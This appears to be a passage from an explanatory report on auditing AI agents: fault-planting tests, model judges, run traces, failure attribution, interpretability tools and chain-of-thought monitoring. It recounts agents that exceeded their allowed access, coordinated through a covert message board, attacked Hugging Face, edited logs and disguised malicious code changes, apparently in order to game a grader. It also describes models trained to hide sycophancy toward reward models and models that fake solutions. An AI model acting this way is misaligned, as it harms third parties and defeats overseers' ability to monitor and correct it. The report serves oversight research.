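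The calculation also assumes that the shop tests one finished version. StrongDM's *The Principles* describes a loop that runs until the held-out scenarios pass and stay passing. Even if the agents never read the scenarios, the results decide which version the company keeps. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without an error. If 20 such versions each get 300 fresh runs, the chance that at least one has no errors is about 63%. The company could avoid this by keeping a second set of scenarios out of the loop and running them once, on the version it intends to release.

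Finally, the planted faults have to resemble real ones. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats this as essential to the technique, and the evidence for faults made by AI is discouraging. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) had five language models write 233,300 short programs, of which 73,785 behaved wrongly. Most of the faults were easy to catch, so the researchers kept only the hardest one for each model and task, leaving 6,066. They assembled sets of AI-written tests that caught as many planted faults as their whole pool of tests could. These sets made about a third of the faulty programs produce a wrong output, but flagged only 1 to 2% of the programs as faulty, because the tests mostly expected the wrong answers.

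If the shop's checker caught only 2% of the agent's real errors, 300 clean runs would give a useless 50% upper bound on the failure rate. This case is pessimistic because Hamidi and colleagues selected difficult faults and used mostly small, cheap models. Still, a shop that catches 80% of its planted errors can't assume that it catches 80% of the real ones. It would learn more by planting errors that customers have reported.

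### Judges that share the builder's blind spots

StrongDM uses language models both to write the code and to judge the results. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a commentary mostly about legal responsibility, objects that the builder and the judge may overlook the same things. If both take "30 days after delivery" to mean 30 working days, they will agree that a refund on day 40 is correct. Running more scenarios won't expose the mistake, because the judge will repeat it each time.

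One remedy is to hide the code from whoever writes the expected results, because a model that sees faulty code tends to treat the code's output as correct. Hamidi and colleagues therefore gave models only the test inputs and a description of the task, and asked them to work out the right answers. Fault detection improved by around 6.6% on average and rose from 1% to 28.6% in the best case, but most of the difficult faults still went undetected.

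Sion and April tested two other remedies, a judge that starts afresh and a judge from another company. They used 46 planted faults and registered their main hypotheses in advance. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults. A second copy of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation, wrote tests from the specification and added more after reading the code. Its tests caught 95.4%. The results differed on only 12 faults, and the fresh copy caught 11 of those more often. In one of them, the program recognised a repeated payment request only within the same login session, so a customer who logged in again could pay twice. The builder had written this part correctly in its program but never tested it.

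The judge from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 85.1%, no more than the builder's own tests. Because the researchers compared only one pair of models, they can't tell whether GPT-5.5 was a worse tester or whether using a different provider brings no benefit. Their results also imply that the builder and both judges missed the same one of the 46 faults in every run, as they would if all three shared a blind spot.

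A judge can also be too strict. If the researchers had released only programs that passed all of the fresh copy's tests, they would have blocked 14 of 15 correct programs. Much of the problem came from their own test software, which ran some tests incorrectly and always recorded them as failures. They discovered this after the builder rejected the supposed errors and explained why. Even with that software fixed, the judge would have blocked 8 of the 15 programs. The study can't show how many bad programs the judge would have stopped, because the builder never produced one.

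Sion and April want people to read the evidence even if they don't read the code. They propose that before any agent starts building the software, a person approves a list of what it has to demonstrate. The person later receives a report that includes whatever remains untested. This would give someone a chance to notice that "30 days" is ambiguous. The study didn't test the lists or the reports, but the researchers did deliberately leave five ambiguities in one specification. The fresh copy usually raised two of them when it worked from the specification before seeing the code, while the builder raised none.

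### From a failed test to a cause

A failed test gives people an input and a wrong result, but that result may have several possible causes, as the $80 refund did. More tests can narrow them down only if the causes lead to different results. For example, if the errors occur only with coats from one supplier, the old memory note becomes the most likely cause.

The SpecBench scores have the same limitation. The fake compiler and the faulty database both passed nearly all the visible tests and did badly on the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues had to read the programs to learn that the compiler relied on stored answers and that the database's features couldn't share information. In a loop like StrongDM's, an agent can keep changing the code until a failed scenario passes, without anyone learning why it failed, and the change may fix only that scenario. Someone has to examine a record of the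 run to find the faulty step.

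## Finding causes from records of a run

With a good trace, an engineer could probably find the cause of the $80 refund in a few minutes. But while the agent is working, the shop has to record everything she will need.

### What a trace should contain

The shop needs several kinds of entry, because each cause of the wrong refund would show up in a different one.

| What to record | What it settles about the $80 refund |
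|---|---|
| Inputs: the full text that the model received | Whether the customer's message contained an instruction to approve the claim |
| Versions of the model, the policy file and the agent's settings | Whether the agent worked from last year's policy |
| Tool calls and their results, word for word | Whether the database returned the wrong delivery date |
| Timing | Whether the agent opened the policy before or after the shop updated it |
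| Links between agents | Which agent passed on the claim, and with what instructions |
| Changes to memory: the old text, the new text and who wrote it | When the note about coats appeared, and which claim led to it |

If all of these entries are in order, the agent most likely miscounted the days.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a program that collects much of this automatically. When an agent starts up, the program wraps each of the agent's public functions in a few lines of code that write one entry when the function starts and another when it finishes or fails, with short summaries of the inputs and outputs. The program also records the text the agent sends to the language model, the reply and any reasoning text that comes with it, as well as requests to databases, websites and file stores.

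Every entry has a time, a number for the run and a number for the step it belongs to. Steps can contain other steps, so the engineer can start at the payment, find the model call that ordered it, and see what the database had returned just before. If several agents work on one claim, they have to pass the run's number along with the claim. Otherwise their entries look like separate runs.

AlSayyad and colleagues report no experiments, so it's unclear how much their design helps engineers find faults. In the shop's case, a summary such as "order found, delivered" would leave out the wrong date. If the logging software fails, the agent carries on, so customers still get their refunds but some refunds may have no trace. The shop might prefer an agent that stops paying refunds whenever it can't write to its log. The fields that all entries share include the agent's name but not the version of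 its instructions.

### When nobody knows which version ran

A missing version number can make a cause impossible to find. In *OOM-RL II*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied their own share-trading system, in which language-model agents make most of the code changes under human direction. In 2026 the trading account did badly for a time and then recovered strongly. The market may have turned against the system's strategy and then back in its favour, but the code and settings also changed during this period, and the system had not kept a complete record of which version produced which recommendation. Liu and Chen therefore can't tell whether one unchanged model was running during both the losses and the recovery, or which change, if any, caused the losses.

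They define what an archive can settle. Let H be the set of all histories that fit the archive and a stated list of assumptions. If at least one history fits, the archive settles a claim C when the claim has the same answer in all of them:

C(h₁) = C(h₂) for every h₁ and h₂ in H

Liu and Chen's condition closely resembles the condition for diagnosability. Engineers check diagnosability before they build a system, for all the runs it could produce, whereas Liu and Chen apply their condition afterwards, to a single archive.

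For example, in March 2026 the system's developers changed how the software looked up its earlier experiments. If an archive contained a recommendation and the resulting trade but not the lookup method in use, it would be equally consistent with the old method and the new one. A stored link from the recommendation to the exact version used would show which it was. Finding out whether the other method would have avoided a loss would still take a comparison, such as re-running the same case with only the version changed.

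An archive should also separate proposals from what actually happened. In June 2026 an AI critic in the same trading system proposed changing a setting that had no effect in the mode then in use. According to a note from two days later, the proposal was never carried out. Anyone who found only the proposal could easily blame a change nobody made. The archive should also distinguish recommended trades from actual ones, because the operator sometimes had to buy a different share from the one the system recommended. Similarly, the shop should separately log the amount the agent proposed, the amount a clerk approved and the amount the bank paid.

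### Who keeps the record

An agent's own account of its work is weaker evidence than a record the agent can't change. An agent can write "checked against policy" without having opened the policy, or it can be honestly mistaken. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They describe an agent that found messages it had written but didn't remember sending, because a restart of its computing environment had wiped part of its recent history. The messages survived because the agent had stored them on another system, and an investigator who relied on the agent's memory would have missed them.

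Agents in the same incident often edited the log files they could reach. The edits did not affect the transcripts that investigators later read (traces of each agent's run, including its reasoning text), because a separate mechanism recorded them. AgentTrace offers less protection because it runs inside the agent's own program and writes files on the same machine. It only adds to these files, but an agent that can run commands on the machine could probably change them by other means. AgentTrace can also send its entries to a separate logging system, which is safer as long as the agent has no access to that system.

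A record from outside the agent usually contains less detail than the agent's trace. The bank's log shows that the shop paid $80 but not why. The shop should therefore keep both records and compare them. If the bank's log includes a payment that appears in no trace, the traces are incomplete.

### Finding the agent and finding the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can find a fault in a trace. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

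Part of the difference arises because there are more steps than agents to choose from. A random guess is right 25% of the time among four agents, but 2% of the time among 50 steps. The step that caused the failure is also hard to recognise because it may look harmless when it happens. Suppose the shop uses one agent to read messages, another to fetch the policy and a third to pay. The third agent makes the wrong payment because the second fetched last year's policy. If the shop knows only that the second agent was responsible, it still has to find out whether that agent fetched the wrong file, misread the right one or received a bad instruction.

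The definition of a decisive step also depends on what would have happened if someone had corrected that step. A person reading the log can only estimate this, and confirming it would require a re-run with the step corrected.

*TRAIL*, by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues at Patronus AI (2025), is closer to what an engineer faces, because a run can contain many errors. It consists of 148 traces of agents answering research questions or repairing software, in which people marked 841 errors. Models had to give both the type and the location of each error, and the best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

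These scores are from 2025 models, and newer models may do much better. But models still did poorly in 2026 on AgentChaosBench, whose makers planted the faults and so knew where each one was without relying on human judgment.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Each benchmark question covers a single run, but in July 2026 investigators had to explain an incident that involved more than a thousand runs. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a target program through a particular weakness. An estimated 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, though nobody intended this. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they shared an internal store of software packages.

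Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages in the package store. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of these 700 ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

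Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Someone who saw only the attack might conclude instead that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

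The evidence for this comes from the agents' reasoning text. An AI investigator read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classed 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they think the two motives often overlapped.

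It's hard to say which agent caused the attack, let alone which step. One agent asked on July 9 whether anyone had a login for Hugging Face. Another found working logins on July 10 and, early the next morning, a way to read files on the company's servers. A third was the first to run its own commands there. Correcting any one of these steps might only have delayed the attack, because hundreds of agents were working on related problems. Even the message board had a forerunner, which other agents had set up about five hours earlier. The attack may therefore have had no decisive step as Who&When defines it. The conditions the agents shared, such as the impossible tasks and the common package store, probably explain more than any single action.

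### Transcripts that covered too little

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began the first visit with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message board entries. OpenAI then added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries. OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, because they didn't know how much was missing.

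On the second visit, the investigators measured how much the transcripts were missing by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the writers of only three in the transcripts. OpenAI later found six of the 15 in a more thorough search. In a larger sample of about 300 messages about the attack, OpenAI traced a quarter to the same transcripts, so the investigators were missing most of the attack.

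Because some transcripts were missing, the investigators also misread the ones they had. Many messages contained the word PHASEONE, which they took for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was part of two agents' names. One of these agents had started the main message board, and the other had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simple search for the name of the message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, which brought the investigators' total to about 1,300. They repeated the test with 100 new messages. An AI investigator found the exact action that had written the message for 93 of them. For another six it found the agent but not the action, often because part of the transcript was missing. It couldn't trace the remaining message.

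Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages. In a random sample of 100 messages, all but one came from those agents. This supports a share of at least 95% with 95% confidence, so "well over" is slightly optimistic. But the improvement over the earlier set is far too large to be due to chance. The investigators could measure this improvement only because they could check the transcripts against a second record, the message board.

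### From writers to readers

OpenAI's copy of the message board contained about 20 million entries, mostly left over from the agents' attempts to cheat on their tasks. The agents had started their messages with "zz", which let the investigators pick out the 1.2 million entries of interest. Most of these were fragments of larger files. After grouping the fragments, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

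Most messages were hard to understand alone, because the agents wrote in dense abbreviations and assumed a lot of context. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol go through each transcript in sections. For each section, it listed the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read and responded to, with a short explanation of each. The investigators could then match writers with readers and see what a message had led to. In a random sample of 30 agents, for example, nine had at some point received work from the main coordinator, either directly or through other agents.

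This method has its own errors. It produced about 110,000 messages, more than the board contained, partly because it counted messages that agents had tried and failed to post. An agent that acts on a suggestion after reading it might also have done so anyway.

To work out what could have caused what, the investigators also needed the order of events. The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for individual actions. But agents sometimes checked a clock, and the investigators estimated the times between those checks. If an agent saw the time 14:00 at its 100th entry and 14:30 at its 160th, they would put the 120th entry at 14:10.

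They checked the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so these tests are weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches in which an agent never looked at a clock. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes.

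### AI investigators and their mistakes

People couldn't have read all this material in six days. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading, so reading 1,300 transcripts of even that length would take one person more than 30 working years. The investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed other agents. The work used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models), or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI supplied the credits for free.

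The AI investigators searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. They listed the relevant passages and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. Another AI investigator then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The AI investigators produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and buried the most important findings.

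The AI investigators also made mistakes that people took some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a graph. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-looking label, but it didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Another AI investigator, asked to review the case, suggested that the first account had been too harsh. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

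GPT-5.6 Sol was also a questionable choice for the investigation because some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have.

People could check some of the work themselves. They read many of the messages and selected parts of the transcripts, tested the reconstructed times, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers about the incident and how the company had compiled the data. False alarms are easy to catch with such checks. The search for agents that considered warning a human produced ten hits, but on closer reading only three to six were real. None of those agents warned anyone.

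Missed cases are much harder to catch. The conclusion that no agent warned a human depends on how likely the sweep was to find such a warning. If five agents had tried to warn someone and the sweep had an independent 50% chance of finding each attempt, the chance of missing all five would be about 3%. With a 10% chance of finding each, it would be about 59%. Investigators could estimate the detection rate by planting invented passages in copies of the transcripts, as engineers plant faults to check their tests.

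### Limits and objections

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions and a period from June 26 to July 13. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. They left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 7, although agents had been leaving each other messages since May. They also didn't examine the agents' later breach of OpenAI's infrastructure.

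The record for the agreed period had gaps. Restarts had wiped parts of many transcripts and others ended too early, so the investigators estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some agents had also exchanged files elsewhere. At least 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that the agents had created, apparently only as small tests.

The investigators couldn't query the internal research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. These measures made the model safer to store, but the investigators had to infer causes from the record alone, since they couldn't re-run an agent without the message board, or with a solvable task, to see what changed.

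OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased other passages. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

Critics objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the data and the credits, could redact the report, and will decide whether to invite the same people again. Some critics thought the investigators should have refused to continue without the records of how the agents began to cooperate. Others asked why the investigators hadn't used another company's model to read the transcripts.

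Wijk and colleagues concede part of this in their report. They say that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. These concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions, and say they took no payment apart from the credits. OpenAI also invited them back twice, the second time with a much fuller set of transcripts.

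The critics are right about the scope, which left some of the most important questions unanswered. Their objection is weaker against what the investigators did find, because a company that controls redactions has little reason to leave in false claims that embarrass it. Statements that something didn't happen deserve more caution, because they depend on both which data OpenAI selected and how the AI investigators read it.

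### What live monitoring caught

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble long before the attack. The *Incident Technical Report* describes how, around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym test and discovered that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

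The agents' activity then brought down the package store late on July 4. Staff took it offline the next day after finding that agents had gained administrator rights over it. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't recognise the significance of the messages. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on July 7, and within a day agents had started a new message board. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until July 20, after another alert and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

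OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It hadn't applied them here because the test was meant to measure everything the models could do. Wijk and colleagues didn't test OpenAI's claim, but they think the filters it uses to block hacking would likely have stopped many of the agents' actions. The claim is also plausible because many agents wrote in their reasoning that they were acting outside their task, so a single transcript could have been enough for a monitor to raise an alarm.

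In June the staff received an alarm but let the test continue. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have led to an earlier response. By June 27 the staff knew which test was responsible and that its agents were leaving each other messages. Investigators understood what the messages could lead to only when they traced them from agent to agent, several weeks after the attack.

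## What reasoning text and internal activations add

If every entry in the refund agent's trace is in order, the engineer can only infer that the agent miscounted the days. The agent's chain of thought might show the miscount, and its activations might show it even if the agent never wrote it down. Researchers measure how much this access helps by planting a fault in a model and seeing which auditors can find it.

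### A model trained to please its grader

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a test of this kind that later studies have reused. According to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor, supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the target model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

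To win, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned what reward models supposedly like and acts on it. Noticing too much chocolate isn't enough, because that is only a symptom. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded without knowing the answer beforehand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the teams' success depended on access to the training data. This isn't surprising, because searching that data for "reward model" soon turns up the invented study.

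People can play this game only once, so Anthropic later gave it to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for reading activations. The agent found the cause in 13% of attempts, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. It tended to settle on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Both the data search and the activation tools were key to finding the cause. These figures may be too high, since Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent.

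It's also unclear how much the activations contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the agents succeeded with an activation tool built from data that included the invented documents, but failed with one built from data without them. The first tool may have worked mainly as an indirect way to search the training data.

### Turning activations into something readable

A language model processes text as tokens, passing each one through a series of layers. Each layer produces a new activation for that token, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers can read these lists in several ways.

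| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | An activation | The probability of one chosen fact, such as "this claim is late" | New examples with known answers |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A short list of features and their strengths | Whether a feature's label predicts where the feature is active |
| Jacobian lens | An activation | A ranked list of words | Whether changing the activation along a word's direction changes the model's behaviour |
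| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words | Questions with known answers |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | A description in words | Whether the description is enough to rebuild the activation, plus tests with known answers |

A developer doesn't have to save the activations during a run if it keeps the exact weights and the complete text, because it can run the text through the model again and compute practically the same activations. If either is missing, any activations that weren't saved are lost.

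A probe is a small classifier. To build one for late claims, the developer could collect activations from 1,000 late claims and 1,000 timely ones. For an activation h, the probe calculates:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe is accurate on new claims, the activations contain information about lateness, but the model may not have used that information when it decided to pay. The probe might also have learned to detect something that accompanies lateness, such as longer messages. The developer also has to know what to look for, so an engineer who never suspected the note about coats wouldn't train a probe for it.

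With a sparse autoencoder, engineers don't have to choose the question in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a feature and each f is its strength, and most strengths are zero. The features come without names, so a person or a language model has to look at texts where a feature is strong and propose a label, such as "late delivery". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable. The dictionary may also lack a feature for a concept that rarely appears in the autoencoder's training data, which would explain why the tool built without the invented documents failed.

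The Jacobian lens produces words directly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a tiny change in an activation h would change the model's final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word fragment in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. Averaging removes effects that depend on a single prompt. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In a model trained to satisfy the biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

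Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these representations affect behaviour. In some safety tests the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed the corresponding parts of the activations, the model showed harmful behaviour that it otherwise had not. A model with all its lens representations suppressed could still write fluently but had trouble with complex internal reasoning. The lens misses most of what a model represents, so it might not reveal a fault in the model's more automatic processing. Its readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the basic method handles only concepts that fit into a single token.

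### Descriptions that can be wrong

Activation oracles give longer answers. They are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). An engineer could ask, "Does the agent treat this claim as late?" A correct answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because the oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). Rephrasing the questions also changed the scores of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own oracles by as much as 10% in either direction.

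A natural language autoencoder works without a question. It consists of two language models. The first writes a description of an activation h, and the second uses only that description to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in the activations, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Both parts of an autoencoder start as copies of the model under study, so building one requires that model's weights. The researchers first train both parts on summaries written by Claude, because some early runs without this step produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

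A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true, so the researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a line rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit", a description of its activation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. In about half the attempts, the model wrote a different ending, usually with "mouse" or "house".

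The descriptions often include invented details. One about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and so are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased under the standard recipe, though the two studies measured somewhat different things. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims by rewarding verifiably true ones for a short period at the end of training. They could do this only for claims about the text, because nobody can check a claim about the model's internal reasoning by rereading its input.

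### Which tools help an auditor

A tool may produce useful evidence that an auditor fails to use. To test this, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests or a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming tasks. They taught each behaviour in two ways, either with examples of it or with documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

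An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examined every target 16 times with each tool. It could always chat with the target, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was correct.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Needs the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many raw texts | No | 58.0% |
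| A helper that has it write the user's next message, many times | No | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the start of many answers for it | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | No | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes activations toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The five tools that used the model's internals worked best on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. The helpers also lost most of their advantage on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had the stronger training. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points in that group.

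The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. One model was sceptical of laws on AI but not of other laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 using a sparse autoencoder and 14 using an activation oracle. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the activation tools helped the investigator find this favouritism. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the training method.

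The investigator sometimes missed evidence that its tools had found. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found features connected with competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The honesty tool made the investigator's job harder because it often led models to admit to faults they didn't have. A more capable investigator might use the same tools better, so the scores in AuditBench shouldn't be read as limits on what activations can reveal.

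Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got more encouraging results with the model trained to please reward models. Their investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find the planted cause using only chat and a natural language autoencoder, although neither had access to the invented documents. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found autoencoder descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The natural language autoencoder's results depended on which layer it was trained on. Descriptions from one trained on a later layer included individual preferences but never their common cause.

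More access didn't always help in this test either. Investigators that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, did better than those that could search all the training data. Those with full access assumed that the fault came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

### Planted faults and real ones

Tests with planted faults have known answers, but those faults may be unusually easy to read from activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can vary with how the developers planted the behaviour, and that tools that help with planted behaviours may not help with natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues give the same caution about their own models, because narrow training changes only a small and readable part of a model's representations.

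Some successes have involved faults that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before a mention of vodka that might have suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The model's replies showed only the wrong language, and without the clue from its activations, there would have been a huge amount of training data to search.

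In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. A trace shows both numbers but not where 491 came from. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked it out before calling the tool. A separate analysis of how features influence one another supported this and showed that the earlier answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did. The shop would want the same kind of evidence if its agent had the right date and still paid on day 43.

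Evidence that a model represented something doesn't prove that the representation caused its decision. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of activations could help identify the cause of a wrong answer. They showed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right answer, followed by one in which the square marked a wrong answer. If the model answered the last question wrongly, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A judge then used a description of the model's activation to decide whether the square had misled it. The judge's performance improved early in the autoencoder's training, but neither more training nor a better design raised it further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a study by Karvonen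 and colleagues in which several activation tools gave no improvement over the transcript alone in predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

A capable AI investigator with a good transcript may gain little from activations when it can infer the fact it needs from the text. Qwen3-8B identified an essay writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay, but Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better still with only the essay.

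### How much a chain of thought contains

Reasoning text takes much less work to read than activations. At Hugging Face it showed that the agents were trying to find out how the scoring worked, which would have been unclear from their actions alone. Its value depends on two properties, which *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) calls legibility and coverage. A chain of thought is legible if a person can follow it, and it has good coverage if it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. "43 days is within the limit, so approve" is legible but has poor coverage, because it omits the note about coats that made the agent use a different limit.

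Emmons and colleagues had a language model grade both properties on difficult benchmarks and found that several leading models scored well, but they didn't test models that were trying to evade a monitor. In the same year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, described this kind of monitoring as a fragile opportunity (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025).

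The chain of thought has since become less dependable in at least one leading model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI bases its concern mostly on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Investigators should still give a harmless-looking chain of thought from Astra less weight than one from Sol. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

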